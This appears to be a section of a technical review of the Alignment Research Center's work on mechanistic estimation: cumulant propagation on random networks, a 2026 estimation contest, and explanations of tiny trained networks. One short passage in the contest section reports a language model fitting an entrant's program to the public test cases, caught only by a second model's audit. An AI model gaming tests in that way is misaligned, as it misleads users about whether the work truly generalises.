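The experiments do use ReLU. Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4 and five sets of random weights for each configuration. For accurate reference answers, they sampled each network 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) times. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single run, so sampling N times has an error of 1/N. At width 256 with four hidden layers, tracking averages and covariances takes about as much arithmetic as 700 runs, so it beats sampling only if its error is below 1/700.

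At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by around 10 to 100 with four. The advantage at four layers held across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spaces its inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for GeLU and tanh were similar to those for ReLU.

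With eight hidden layers, the method does worse than sampling once K reaches 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and in the experiments it grew roughly as Lᴷ. Doubling the depth from four layers to eight would then multiply the error at K = 4 by about 16, while sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. The factorized calculation also needs about twice as much compute relative to sampling. Together, these changes make the method about 32 times worse relative to sampling, enough to remove most or all of its advantage at four layers. A wider network would restore that advantage. In narrow networks the method does badly, and tracking more cumulants can even increase the error.

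Later work on much deeper networks found the same weakness. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an entry in ARC's public contest to improve on these algorithms. The contest's networks had width 256 and depth 32. Tracking the third-order cumulants in full would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the computing budget. An approximation that needed less computation, with learned corrections, had about four times the squared error of quasi-Monte Carlo for the same amount of arithmetic.

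These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. In running time, cumulant propagation still beats sampling with two hidden layers, but it often loses in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unoptimized code, which spends most of its time on a small share of the operations. Their count also excludes some redundant work that their program does. A cumulant doesn't depend on the order of its units, so efficient code could calculate each one once instead of many times. In the basic version with K = 4, removing this repetition cuts the operations for multiplying fourth-order cumulants by the weights to about 16% of what the program performs. Better software could plausibly achieve these savings, but nobody has yet shown them in running time at the depths where the method currently loses.

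It is also unclear whether the method is always mechanistic. For ReLU, the algorithm can calculate the Hermite coefficients with exact formulas. For GeLU and tanh, it evaluates the function at 100 chosen points and takes a weighted average. Wu and colleagues concede that this is arguably a form of sampling and leave the question for later. It matters little in practice, since 100 points are enough to average a smooth function of one variable accurately.

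### Rare outputs

ARC cares most about rare events, so Wu and colleagues also replaced the last activation function with a threshold, which returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input is above 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold as the fourth. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples.

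For probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, that much sampling is on average worse than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, and it outperformed the alternatives down to around two in a hundred million.

The third-order cumulants make the difference. One of the alternatives sampled the mean and variance of the input to the threshold and assumed a normal distribution. Getting the mean and variance from cumulant propagation instead hardly changed its accuracy, so most of its error came from the shape of the distribution. Suppose that the threshold is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution crosses it with a probability of 2.1 in a million. If the distribution also has a skewness of 0.1, which is too slight to see in a graph, the first correction is

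$$\frac{0.1}{6}\,(4.6^2-1)\,\frac{e^{-4.6^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 3.4\times10^{-6},$$

and the estimate rises to 5.5 in a million. A detail that hardly affects the average can more than double the probability of a rare event. Wu and colleagues also tried measuring the third-order cumulant by sampling, and this was less accurate than propagating it.

This result is more encouraging for ARC than the savings on ordinary averages, because sampling is weakest at estimating the probability of rare events. But it doesn't extend to the one-in-a-billion failures that ARC worries about, since none of the methods did much better than guessing zero at such low probabilities. The rare event in this test is also a mild one, at the far end of a nearly normal distribution. A dangerous output in a trained model might instead depend on a specific mechanism that makes the distribution far from normal.

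### Training a network without running it

An estimate from cumulant propagation changes smoothly with the weights, so a computer can calculate how to adjust the weights to lower it. Wu and colleagues used this to train a small "student" network to imitate a random "teacher", a process known as distillation. The teacher had hidden layers of width 16 and the student of width 8, with four hidden layers each. For each pair of outputs A and B, the quantity to minimize was

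$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2]=(\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

To estimate all the terms at once, they treated the two networks as one network with two separate halves that receive the same input, and ran cumulant propagation with K = 2. They compared this with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates the loss from a small batch of random inputs at each step. A batch of 36 inputs took about as much arithmetic as cumulant propagation.

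Both methods trained the student, but stochastic gradient descent did slightly better after 256 steps. One likely reason is that the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins, so the guarantees for cumulant propagation no longer apply. Also, errors from random batches tend to cancel over many steps, while cumulant propagation can be wrong in the same direction every time. The experiment by Wu and colleagues therefore shows that a network can be trained with cumulant propagation, but not that this works better than stochastic gradient descent. Fischer and others had already tried a similar approach in 2022, training small models on images of handwritten digits by tracking averages and covariances.

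### Why random weights are the easy case

Random weights make cumulant propagation accurate because they cause high-order effects to cancel. Suppose a layer has 256 activations, and every third-order cumulant of three different activations has the same positive value. The input to a unit in the next layer is a weighted sum of these activations, so its third-order cumulant combines about 2.8 million such terms. With random signs on the weights, nearly all of these terms cancel. If training had made every weight positive, the terms would add up to a result about 1,700 times larger.

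Training can produce this sort of alignment at any order whenever doing so lowers the loss. A tenth-order cumulant might then matter more than all the covariances, but the algorithm would have dropped it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects cumulant propagation to fail in the worst case even for a network with one hidden layer in which only the final weights have been selected. ARC hopes the estimator could use an explanation to determine which high-order terms to keep.

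The Alignment Research Center compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator that follows a network through training has to work on random networks first. ARC expects the inductive step, keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

Even the base case isn't complete. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps rising. Wu and colleagues leave the same questions open for weights that are not independent or not normally distributed. ARC also wants to handle random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. It expects these to be much harder, because interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance when weights repeat. A recurrent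 network can in principle perform any computation, so ARC thinks solving this case might be major progress toward the full matching sampling principle.

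## Do these methods win when outsiders compete against them?

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to beat its estimation methods in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it ran with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. Anyone could submit a program that estimates the average outputs of random networks, using any method, including sampling. When ARC announced the contest in May, it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. In the first phase, the best documented entries all used refined forms of sampling. In the second phase, on wider and shallower networks, an entry that used no sampling beat plain sampling by a factor of about 200.

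### The task and the score

Each program received the weights of a random ReLU network and had to return the average output of every unit in the last layer. The organizers compared these estimates Ŷ with reference values Y from about a billion runs of each network. If C is the amount of arithmetic a program used and B is its budget, the score on a network with n units per layer is

$$\text{score}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat Y_i-Y_i\big)^2\times\max\!\Big(0.1,\frac{C}{B}\Big),$$

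and lower is better. (The June rules had 0.5 in place of 0.1.) A program that went over budget had its answers replaced by zeros.

Plain sampling gets about the same score however much of the budget it uses, because halving the number of runs halves the compute and doubles the squared error. But below a tenth of the budget, using less compute no longer improves the score, which hurts analytic methods that need very little. ARC's example program for covariance propagation used 2.35% of the budget in Phase 2 but was scored as if it had used 10%.

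| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth ÷ width | Budget, in runs of the network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | about 33,000 | none |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | about 65,000 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, to 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | about 65,000 | $100,000 |

Of the $100,000 in Phase 2 prizes, $80,000 was for the three best scores on networks that no entrant had seen, and $20,000 was for the best algorithmic idea. Phase 1 had a similar prize of $10,000 for algorithmic ideas. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favor new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code written by language models.

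### Phase 1: sampling wins at depth 32

Some twenty entrants, most of whom go by usernames, published accounts of their Phase 1 methods. One of them, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, compared the results. Team Puffi, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, described two entries, one mechanistic and one built purely for the score, which makes for a convenient comparison:

| Phase 1 method | Score, in billionths |
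|---|---|
| ARC's covariance-propagation example | 6,620 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | 1,650 |
| Plain sampling | 647 |
| Team Puffi's other entry | 91 |
| The leader, whose method is unpublished | 18 |

Team Puffi's mechanistic entry did 2.6 times worse than plain sampling, and its other entry did seven times better. The second entry used only about half the budget, yet its squared error was 3.4 times lower than that of plain sampling with the full budget. In *Phase 1 write-up*, another participant's carefully calibrated version of cumulant propagation also did worse than their sampling entry, scoring 1,768 against 307 (lower is better).

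The analytic methods failed because of depth. The entrant hyojun_kwon found that in these networks an error in an estimated average neither grows nor fades from one layer to the next, so errors from all 32 layers accumulate. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory on a 122-gigabyte machine. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first version of jamesrahenry's survey, methods that track only averages and covariances can't get below a score of about 860 at this depth.

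That limit comes more from accumulated error than from what such methods track. Another entrant, trim_qewas, gave the calculation the true averages and covariances at every layer, which would be unavailable to any real entry. With them, the calculation would have scored 55, better than any documented entry.

### Choosing the inputs well

Team Puffi's better entry runs the network on a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs. The contest's networks add no constants to their weighted sums, so doubling an input doubles every output. A random input's length is also independent of its direction. The average over lengths is therefore known exactly, and only directions are left to sample:

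$$\mathbb{E}[M(X)]=\mathbb{E}\|X\|\cdot\mathbb{E}\!\left[M\!\left(\frac{X}{\|X\|}\right)\right],\qquad \mathbb{E}\|X\|\approx 15.98\ \text{ for 256 inputs.}$$

Four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions from Kerdock codes, which come from the theory of error-correcting codes. The set has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular axes, with each axis used in both directions. Any two axes from different groups meet at 86.4 degrees, so the directions cover the sphere very evenly. Team Puffi found that random inputs gave more than twice the squared error of this set. The entrant Kellen Heraty then proved, using an approximation for infinitely wide networks, that no other fixed set of that many directions with positive weights could do more than 0.024% better.

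This is still sampling in ARC's sense. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) states that quasi-Monte Carlo methods are not mechanistic. Analytic methods did help in a supporting role. Team Puffi calculated the first nine layers analytically and used the result to correct the sampled average, which cut the squared error by 17.6%.

### Most high scorers published nothing

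One entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. Competitors for the score prizes had good reason to keep their methods secret. The published methods are therefore a poor guide to what the best entrants did, and sampling is known to have won only among the entrants who described their methods.

The two entries at the top of the table had scores of about 0.1 and 1.5, far beyond what any known method could explain, and a final rescoring removed them without a public explanation. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant had already flagged a submission that used exactly the same amount of arithmetic on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones. Another entrant disclosed a bug in the software that counted arithmetic, which roughly doubled the effective budget. Phase 2 had much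 stricter rules about what code could run.

The rescoring left an entrant called ednacob in first place with a score of 18, which is 35 times better than plain sampling. The entry's squared error is about a fifth of what the Kerdock directions achieve, which suggests, given Heraty's theorem, that it doesn't use a fixed set of points with positive weights. jamesrahenry thinks the entry may adapt its weights to each network, though outsiders can't check this. If it does, it would still be a form of sampling.

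### Phase 2: the analytic methods come back

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling, and that the organizers changed the shape of the networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

The change was large by ARC's own theory. The error bound that Wu and colleagues conjecture for third-order cumulant propagation is 512 times lower on the Phase 2 networks than on the Phase 1 networks. The effect is visible in ARC's covariance-propagation example, which hardly changed between phases. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* gives the example's Phase 1 score as 6,620, ten times worse than plain sampling. In Phase 2 the example scored 393, three times better than plain sampling's score of about 1,200.

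The best-documented Phase 2 entry did far better than that. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported a score of 5.4, which ranked tenth out of 139 on 10 September. Plain sampling would need about 220 times as much arithmetic to be as accurate. Even if all of Team Puffi's sevenfold gain over plain sampling carried over to the new shape, sampling would still need about 30 times as much arithmetic.

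504aldo started from ARC's third-order algorithm, which would have needed 3.7 times the budget on these networks. The next layer's ReLU uses only two parts of the third-order cumulants: each unit's skewness, and a table with one entry for every pair of units. Computing only these parts reduced the computation to half the budget. Fourth-order cumulants also mattered, but treating them fully would have taken nearly the whole budget alone. 504aldo found that most of the fourth-order information the algorithm needed is almost proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. Using this relation halved the squared error and added almost no computation. Compressing the contributions of older layers and multiplying matrices more efficiently then reduced the total to a quarter of the budget.

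The constants came from a fit to eight of the public networks, so the method assumes that other random networks are similar. But it never runs the network it is applied to.

By this point, adding sampling no longer helped much. Early in Phase 2, *Complementary errors beat either branch* had described a mixture of three parts covariance propagation to one part sampling, which scored 304, about 25% better than its starting point. 504aldo tried a similar mixture with the stronger analytic estimate. Sampling would have needed at least 33 times less variance to be useful, but the best available trick reduced it only by a factor of 1.5.

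504aldo doesn't know what the leaders did. In September the leaders had slightly lower squared errors than 504aldo and used about 15% of the budget, so their scores were around half of 504aldo's. Neither ARC nor AIcrowd seems to have announced final results or prizes for either phase by early December 2026, although a participant had said the winners would be named on 15 November. ARC's post of 4 December doesn't discuss the contest. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must release their code under an open-source license, so it should eventually become clear whether the best programs used sampling.

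### How much the shape of the network decides

Phase 1 is only weak evidence against ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithm, because entrants had less than two months to find one. ARC also already knew that its methods broke down in deep, narrow networks. But the matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for every architecture, and nobody has published a mechanistic estimator that does as well as plain sampling on networks 256 wide and 32 deep. The principle allows a constant factor in running time, so a loss by a factor of 2.6 on networks of one size doesn't contradict it, but ARC's claim is unsupported there.

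Which method won depended on the sampling budget as well as the network's width and depth. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at 35 combinations of width and depth, giving sampling only two runs per unit of width. The depth at which sampling caught up rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. At width 256 and depth 32, the two methods were about equal with 512 sampling runs. With 65,000 runs, sampling is far more accurate, because its error keeps falling while the analytic method's error stays the same unless it tracks more information.

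Phase 2 is better evidence for ARC's methods than ARC's own experiments, since outsiders had money at stake and were free to sample. But the organizers chose a network shape that favored those methods, so the direction of the result was predictable. The size of the margin was harder to predict, especially since ARC's published third-order algorithm didn't fit in the compute budget.

### What the language models contributed

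ARC encouraged entrants to use language models. It called this one of the contest's experiments because it wasn't sure anyone could draw general insights from programs written mostly by AI. Nearly every team used language models. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. Andrei Bulzan, who submitted an 82-page report on a Phase 1 entry, used billions of tokens and edited no code by hand. He suspected that so many teams arrived at similar designs partly because they were asking similar models.

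Some of this work was flawed. GPT-5.5 fitted its program to the public test cases while working for one entrant, who noticed only because a second model audited the code. Pepper, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, built a learned estimator around an attention mechanism that had almost no effect. Removing it would have changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure and reduced computation by 61%.

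But the link between fourth-order cumulants and covariances is the kind of structural insight ARC was hoping for, and Team Puffi had found a related one in Phase 1. The team's mechanistic entry rebuilt the fourth-order cumulants from at most four patterns in the covariances, an idea borrowed from cosmology. On deep networks, this gave about half the squared error of ARC's fourth-order method with roughly 1/200 of the compute. Nobody has explained why 504aldo's version works. When another entrant found that the relation failed in deep layers, the two worked out that they had measured different quantities, and 504aldo corrected a mislabeled claim in the write-up. Others mostly used the code without investigating it, and at least 13 exact copies appeared under other people's accounts.

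ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. The measure was the sum of an estimator's squared errors over budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. For sampling, this sum is σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. Under the conjecture, some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum. This would have given ARC a purely formal goal to hand to AI systems in place of the undefined word "mechanistic". Hilton and colleagues report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a central version of the conjecture that year, just as they were about to publish after about a person-year of work. They verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean.

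They regard it as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, but they call the project a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They also note that quasi-Monte Carlo often passes the same test without being mechanistic. The contest's score has this weakness too. A method can score well just by choosing its inputs well, so ARC still has to read the write-ups to tell whether it is mechanistic.

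## What has been explained in trained networks so far?

Trained networks would have been a poor choice for the contest. As Hilton told a commenter, entrants who know how the networks are produced can use a lot of compute beforehand to fit a formula that predicts a network's average output from its weights. Such a formula explains nothing, but mechanistic methods would have trouble beating it.

ARC has studied trained networks one at a time, and most of them are tiny. It has a convincing explanation of a network with 10 weights and a fairly good explanation of one with 32. It has not yet managed to explain a third, which has 432 weights. It has also made partial theoretical progress on very wide networks in which only the last layer is trained.

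The tiny networks come from AlgZoo, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights that ARC released in January 2026. Each does one simple task. ARC argues that researchers have focused too much on partly understanding enormous models, at the expense of fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC considers explaining these networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.

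ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation of that accuracy. For a network that chooses among ten positions, 10% is such an estimate, but a very poor one if the network is right 95% of the time.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that take a list of n numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.4, 0.9, 2.0, 1.1, 0.6, the right answer is the fourth position.

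These are recurrent networks. They read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Between steps, a network keeps a hidden state h, which has one entry for each of its units. It starts with h₀ = 0 and computes

$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\big)\ \text{ for } t=0,\ldots,n-1,\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_n.$$

W^{hi} brings in the new number, W^{hh} carries over the old state, and W^{oh} turns the final state into a score for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

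### Ten weights, explained completely

The smallest network that ARC analyzes from this family has two units and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network is correct if Δ is positive whenever x₀ > x₁ and negative whenever x₁ > x₀.

Multiplying everything that enters a ReLU unit by a positive constant, and dividing everything that leaves it by the same constant, has no effect on the scores. ARC uses this freedom to make the two input weights exactly +1 and −1. The other weights then have the form

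$$W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p & q\\ r & -s\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+ & -\\ - & +\end{pmatrix},$$

where p and s are between 0 and 1, q and r are at least 1, and the second table gives only the signs.

Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step, the first unit holds x₀ and the second holds 0. After the second step they hold

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-p\,x_0),\qquad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(r\,x_0-x_1),$$

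and Δ = Bu₂ − Au₁, where A and B are positive numbers that come from the output weights. Because p is at most 1 and r is at least 1, there are three cases:

| Range of x₁ | Active units | Δ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below p x₀ | second only | B(r x₀ − x₁), positive | always |
| Between p x₀ and r x₀ | both | (Br + Ap)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ | nearly always |
| Above r x₀ | first only | −A(x₁ − p x₀), negative | always |

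Negative values of x₀ give three more regions of the same kind. In all six, Δ has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ with positive coefficients. The network can make mistakes only in the two middle regions, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. It would make none there if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and training has made them equal to within about one part in 2,048.

Suppose a₀ is larger by that amount. For the inputs 1 and 1.0002, Δ is then slightly positive, so the network wrongly reports that the second number is smaller. Such mistakes occur only when the inputs fall between the line x₁ = x₀ and the line where the network actually switches its answer, x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀. Near a slope of 1, the angle between two lines is half the difference in their slopes. Each middle region therefore contributes a sliver of half of 1/2,048 radians, and the two together make 1/2,048. Standard normal inputs point in every direction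 equally often, so the error rate is this angle's share of the full circle:

$$\frac{1/2{,}048}{2\pi}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

The measured error rate is very close to this estimate, which takes only a few arithmetic operations to compute. One would expect a single error in 13,000 samples, and measuring the rate to within 10% would take more than a million samples.

ARC also counts the surprise in this explanation, that is, how many bits' worth of facts about the weights it had to check:

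| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W^{hh} is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in both middle regions | 22 |

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. I think 36 bits would be enough, since the sizes of the weights in W^{hh} already determine which coefficient is larger in the outer regions. ARC can claim a full understanding only if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimization that training applied to the network. ARC hasn't measured that number, but at least 40 is plausible, because it probably took optimization to make the coefficients in the middle regions nearly equal.

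The explanation also shows how to build a better network. If every weight is +1 or −1 with the signs above, then p = r = 1, the middle region disappears, and the accuracy is exactly 100%.

### Thirty-two weights, explained more or less

ARC calls this analysis pretty much brute force, because it goes through the regions one at a time. That works for six regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and checking each one adds surprise. The explanation would soon take more bits than the weights, and the calculation would take longer than sampling.

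This is already a concern for the next network, which has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the work by finding approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one calculation could cover several regions. It produced two estimates that rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of compute. They roughly match the efficiency of sampling when averaged over copies of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but says this is less clear. Its analysis again led to a better hand-built network, which is right 99.99% of the time.

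The largest of these networks for which ARC claims to match sampling has 32 weights, and that result took people careful work.

### What ARC found in 432 weights

The third network has 16 units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to examine one by one, so ARC looked for units whose values have a simple meaning, which is how researchers usually try to reverse-engineer networks.

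After rescaling, units 2 and 4 form a small circuit that hardly depends on the other units:

$$h^{(2)}_{t+1}\approx h^{(2)}_t+h^{(4)}_t,\qquad h^{(4)}_{t+1}\approx \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_t-h^{(2)}_t-h^{(4)}_t\big).$$

Suppose the two units add up to the largest number so far, or to 0 if every number has been negative. Unit 2 then becomes equal to this maximum, and unit 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds it. Their sum is again the largest number so far, so by induction this holds at every step.

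Three more units use this circuit:

$$\begin{aligned}h^{(6)}_{t+1}&\approx\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h^{(2)}_t-x_t\big),\\ h^{(7)}_{t+1}&\approx\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h^{(2)}_t+h^{(4)}_t-x_t\big),\\ h^{(1)}_{t+1}&\approx\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h^{(2)}_t+h^{(4)}_t+h^{(6)}_t-h^{(7)}_t-x_t\big).\end{aligned}$$

Here is what they compute for the five numbers in the earlier example, taking the approximations as exact:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
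|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

In the last row, unit 7 holds the maximum of all five numbers, 2.0, minus the latest number, 0.6. Unit 6 holds the same difference, but its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest. Unit 1 leaves out the number before that, 2.0, so its maximum drops to the second-largest number, 1.1, and its value drops to 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5.

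A leave-one-out maximum, as ARC calls it, is the largest number that remains when one number is left out of a list. It is the same as the list's maximum unless the number left out was the largest, in which case it is the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 units and is 99% accurate.

This is real understanding, but it doesn't give an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It covers five of the 16 units, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC couldn't simplify. The hand-built network has six more units than the trained one, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in it. ARC also treated weights close to 1 or 0 as exactly 1 or 0 and hasn't worked out how much error this causes. The error is larger for more complicated units.

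I suspect those small errors are a large part of the problem. The trained network is wrong 4.7% of the time, almost five times as often as the handmade one. A description of what the units approximately compute can explain why the network is usually right, but the number to be estimated depends on when those approximations fail.

### The open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same compute. One run of the network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. A hundred runs give the accuracy to within about two percentage points, and 10,000 runs, which a laptop can do in well under a second, give it to within about 0.2 percentage points.

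The squared error has to be an average over many networks, because an estimate for a single one could be close by luck. One way to get them is to add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and test the method on many noisy copies. Training new networks from different random seeds is better but takes more compute. AlgZoo includes five such networks of the same shape. An exact calculation for the original network wouldn't be enough, and neither would a method that works on all of the networks but takes more compute than sampling.

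Gabriel Wu's estimator for a network that picks the largest of ten numbers shows how demanding this kind of explanation is. It overestimated the accuracy of noisy copies of the network by about 2.5 percentage points, and sampling needs at most 400 runs to be that accurate.

ARC said it would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough. Two people posted attempts to explain the 432-weight network in comments on ARC's announcement. The first commenter found that the signals reaching units 1, 6, 7 and 8 are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in those signals. It agrees with the leave-one-out maxima and also covers a unit that ARC hadn't described. But the commenter got the coefficients by fitting observed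 activations, not from the network's weights, and said the result was far from a complete explanation.

The second attempt, by Martin Keane, went further. Keane found that the final hidden state moves along a spiral as the position of the second-largest number changes, and that the output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller offset encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Hilton asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLU units are active at each step. With that pattern fixed, each step is linear, so the steps after the second of the two large numbers combine into one matrix, which is different for each pair of positions.

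Keane's work contains what a mechanistic estimate would need, but he didn't report one. His results also suggest why it would be hard to get. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes on ordinary inputs must come from the other eight numbers. An estimate based only on the two largest numbers would miss the entire 4.7% error rate.

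A participant in ARC's contest described a third attempt, called ATLAS, in the comments on *Returning to ARC*. According to a summary written by Claude Fable, ATLAS uses the 432-weight network's weights to compute an accuracy of 0.953019, which exactly matches the sampled value. It attributes every mistake to two numbers of neighboring rank being too close together for the network to separate. For the 10-weight network, it gives an error rate of 1 in 12,915, which agrees well with ARC's estimate.

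The match looks suspiciously close to me. A sampled accuracy would typically be within half a millionth of the true one only after about 180 billion runs, and even then the difference wouldn't be exactly zero. More likely, both figures come from the same sample, and ATLAS sorts the mistakes in it by type. In any case, the summary includes no comparison with the compute needed for sampling and no average over noisy or retrained versions of this network. The code is private, so outsiders can't run those tests.

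None of the three attempts meets the challenge. About six months after the announcement, Hilton called the progress in its comments "fairly marginal" and wrote that "we are not much closer to succeeding". He knew of no other work on these networks, though he excluded research at ARC that might help indirectly. Someone replying on ARC's behalf under *Returning to ARC* went further, saying that ARC can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. This seems to conflict with ARC's claim to fully understand a network with 10 weights. I think the difference is that people explained that network by hand, whereas ARC wants an algorithm that finds explanations and keeps working as networks grow. ARC describes its AlgZoo analyses as mainly a warm-up for developing such an algorithm.

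An algorithm for AlgZoo's second-largest-number networks would also lack a base case to build on, because these networks are recurrent and ARC doesn't yet have an estimator for recurrent networks, even those with random weights.

### A wide network with a trained last layer

ARC's other line of work on trained networks doesn't depend on people finding meaningful units. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer's weights W are random and the second layer's weights v come from training. Before the last activation function, such a network computes

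$$f(x)=\sum_{i} v_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where w_i holds the first-layer weights of hidden unit i. ARC split the task in two. First, given a suitable explanation, the estimator has to match sampling for every possible v, on average over the random weights in W. Second, another algorithm has to produce that explanation from a complete record of training, in time proportional to the length of the record.

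Cumulant propagation can fail on these networks, because training v can make the high-order cumulants that it drops too large to ignore. Suppose the hidden units use tanh, and training makes f(x) nearly equal to the product of three inputs, x₁x₂x₃. The mean of f is then 0 and its variance is 1. Its odd cumulants are all zero, but the even ones grow quickly:

$$\kappa_2=1,\qquad \kappa_4=24,\qquad \kappa_6=3{,}000.$$

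If the last activation function is ReLU, the network's average output is about 0.254. An estimator that keeps only the mean and variance treats f as normal and returns 0.399, which is 57% too high. Adding the standard correction for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0, which is even further off. A wider hidden layer doesn't help, because the error comes from the function the network learned.

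ARC's alternative is to describe f directly. A polynomial in many variables can approximate f, and Hermite polynomials are convenient building blocks for it, as they were for activation functions. With n₀ inputs, the coefficients of degree d fill a d-dimensional table with n₀ᵈ entries. ARC named these tables after the Hebrew letter shin (ש). Every cumulant of f is then a sum of terms, each computed by linking copies of the tables and summing the products of their entries. The variance, for example, is a weighted sum of the squares of all the coefficients.

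The estimator receives the tables as its explanation. An explanation may be about as long as the trained weights, and here there is one trained weight per hidden unit. With 100 inputs and a million hidden units, for example, the explanation can hold about a million numbers, enough for a full table of degree three. ARC says every table the estimator needs will fit, as long as sampling would get fewer runs than there are hidden units. It also believes an algorithm could learn the tables alongside training.

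ARC hadn't solved the problem of adding up the infinitely many terms. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force, but if the layer is merely large, it has to be more selective. ARC was looking for faster ways to combine linked tables and for a way to recognize terms too small to matter. A term can contribute substantially only if every table in it can greatly magnify some input, so the estimator could drop a term as soon as it reached a table that can't.

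ARC acknowledged that even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm would be complicated. It was still hopeful, because a method that matches sampling in the worst case might beat it in typical cases. The setting is also narrow. The network has a single hidden layer much wider than its input, the inputs are normally distributed, and the first layer isn't trained, so the network can only recombine random features rather than learn new ones.

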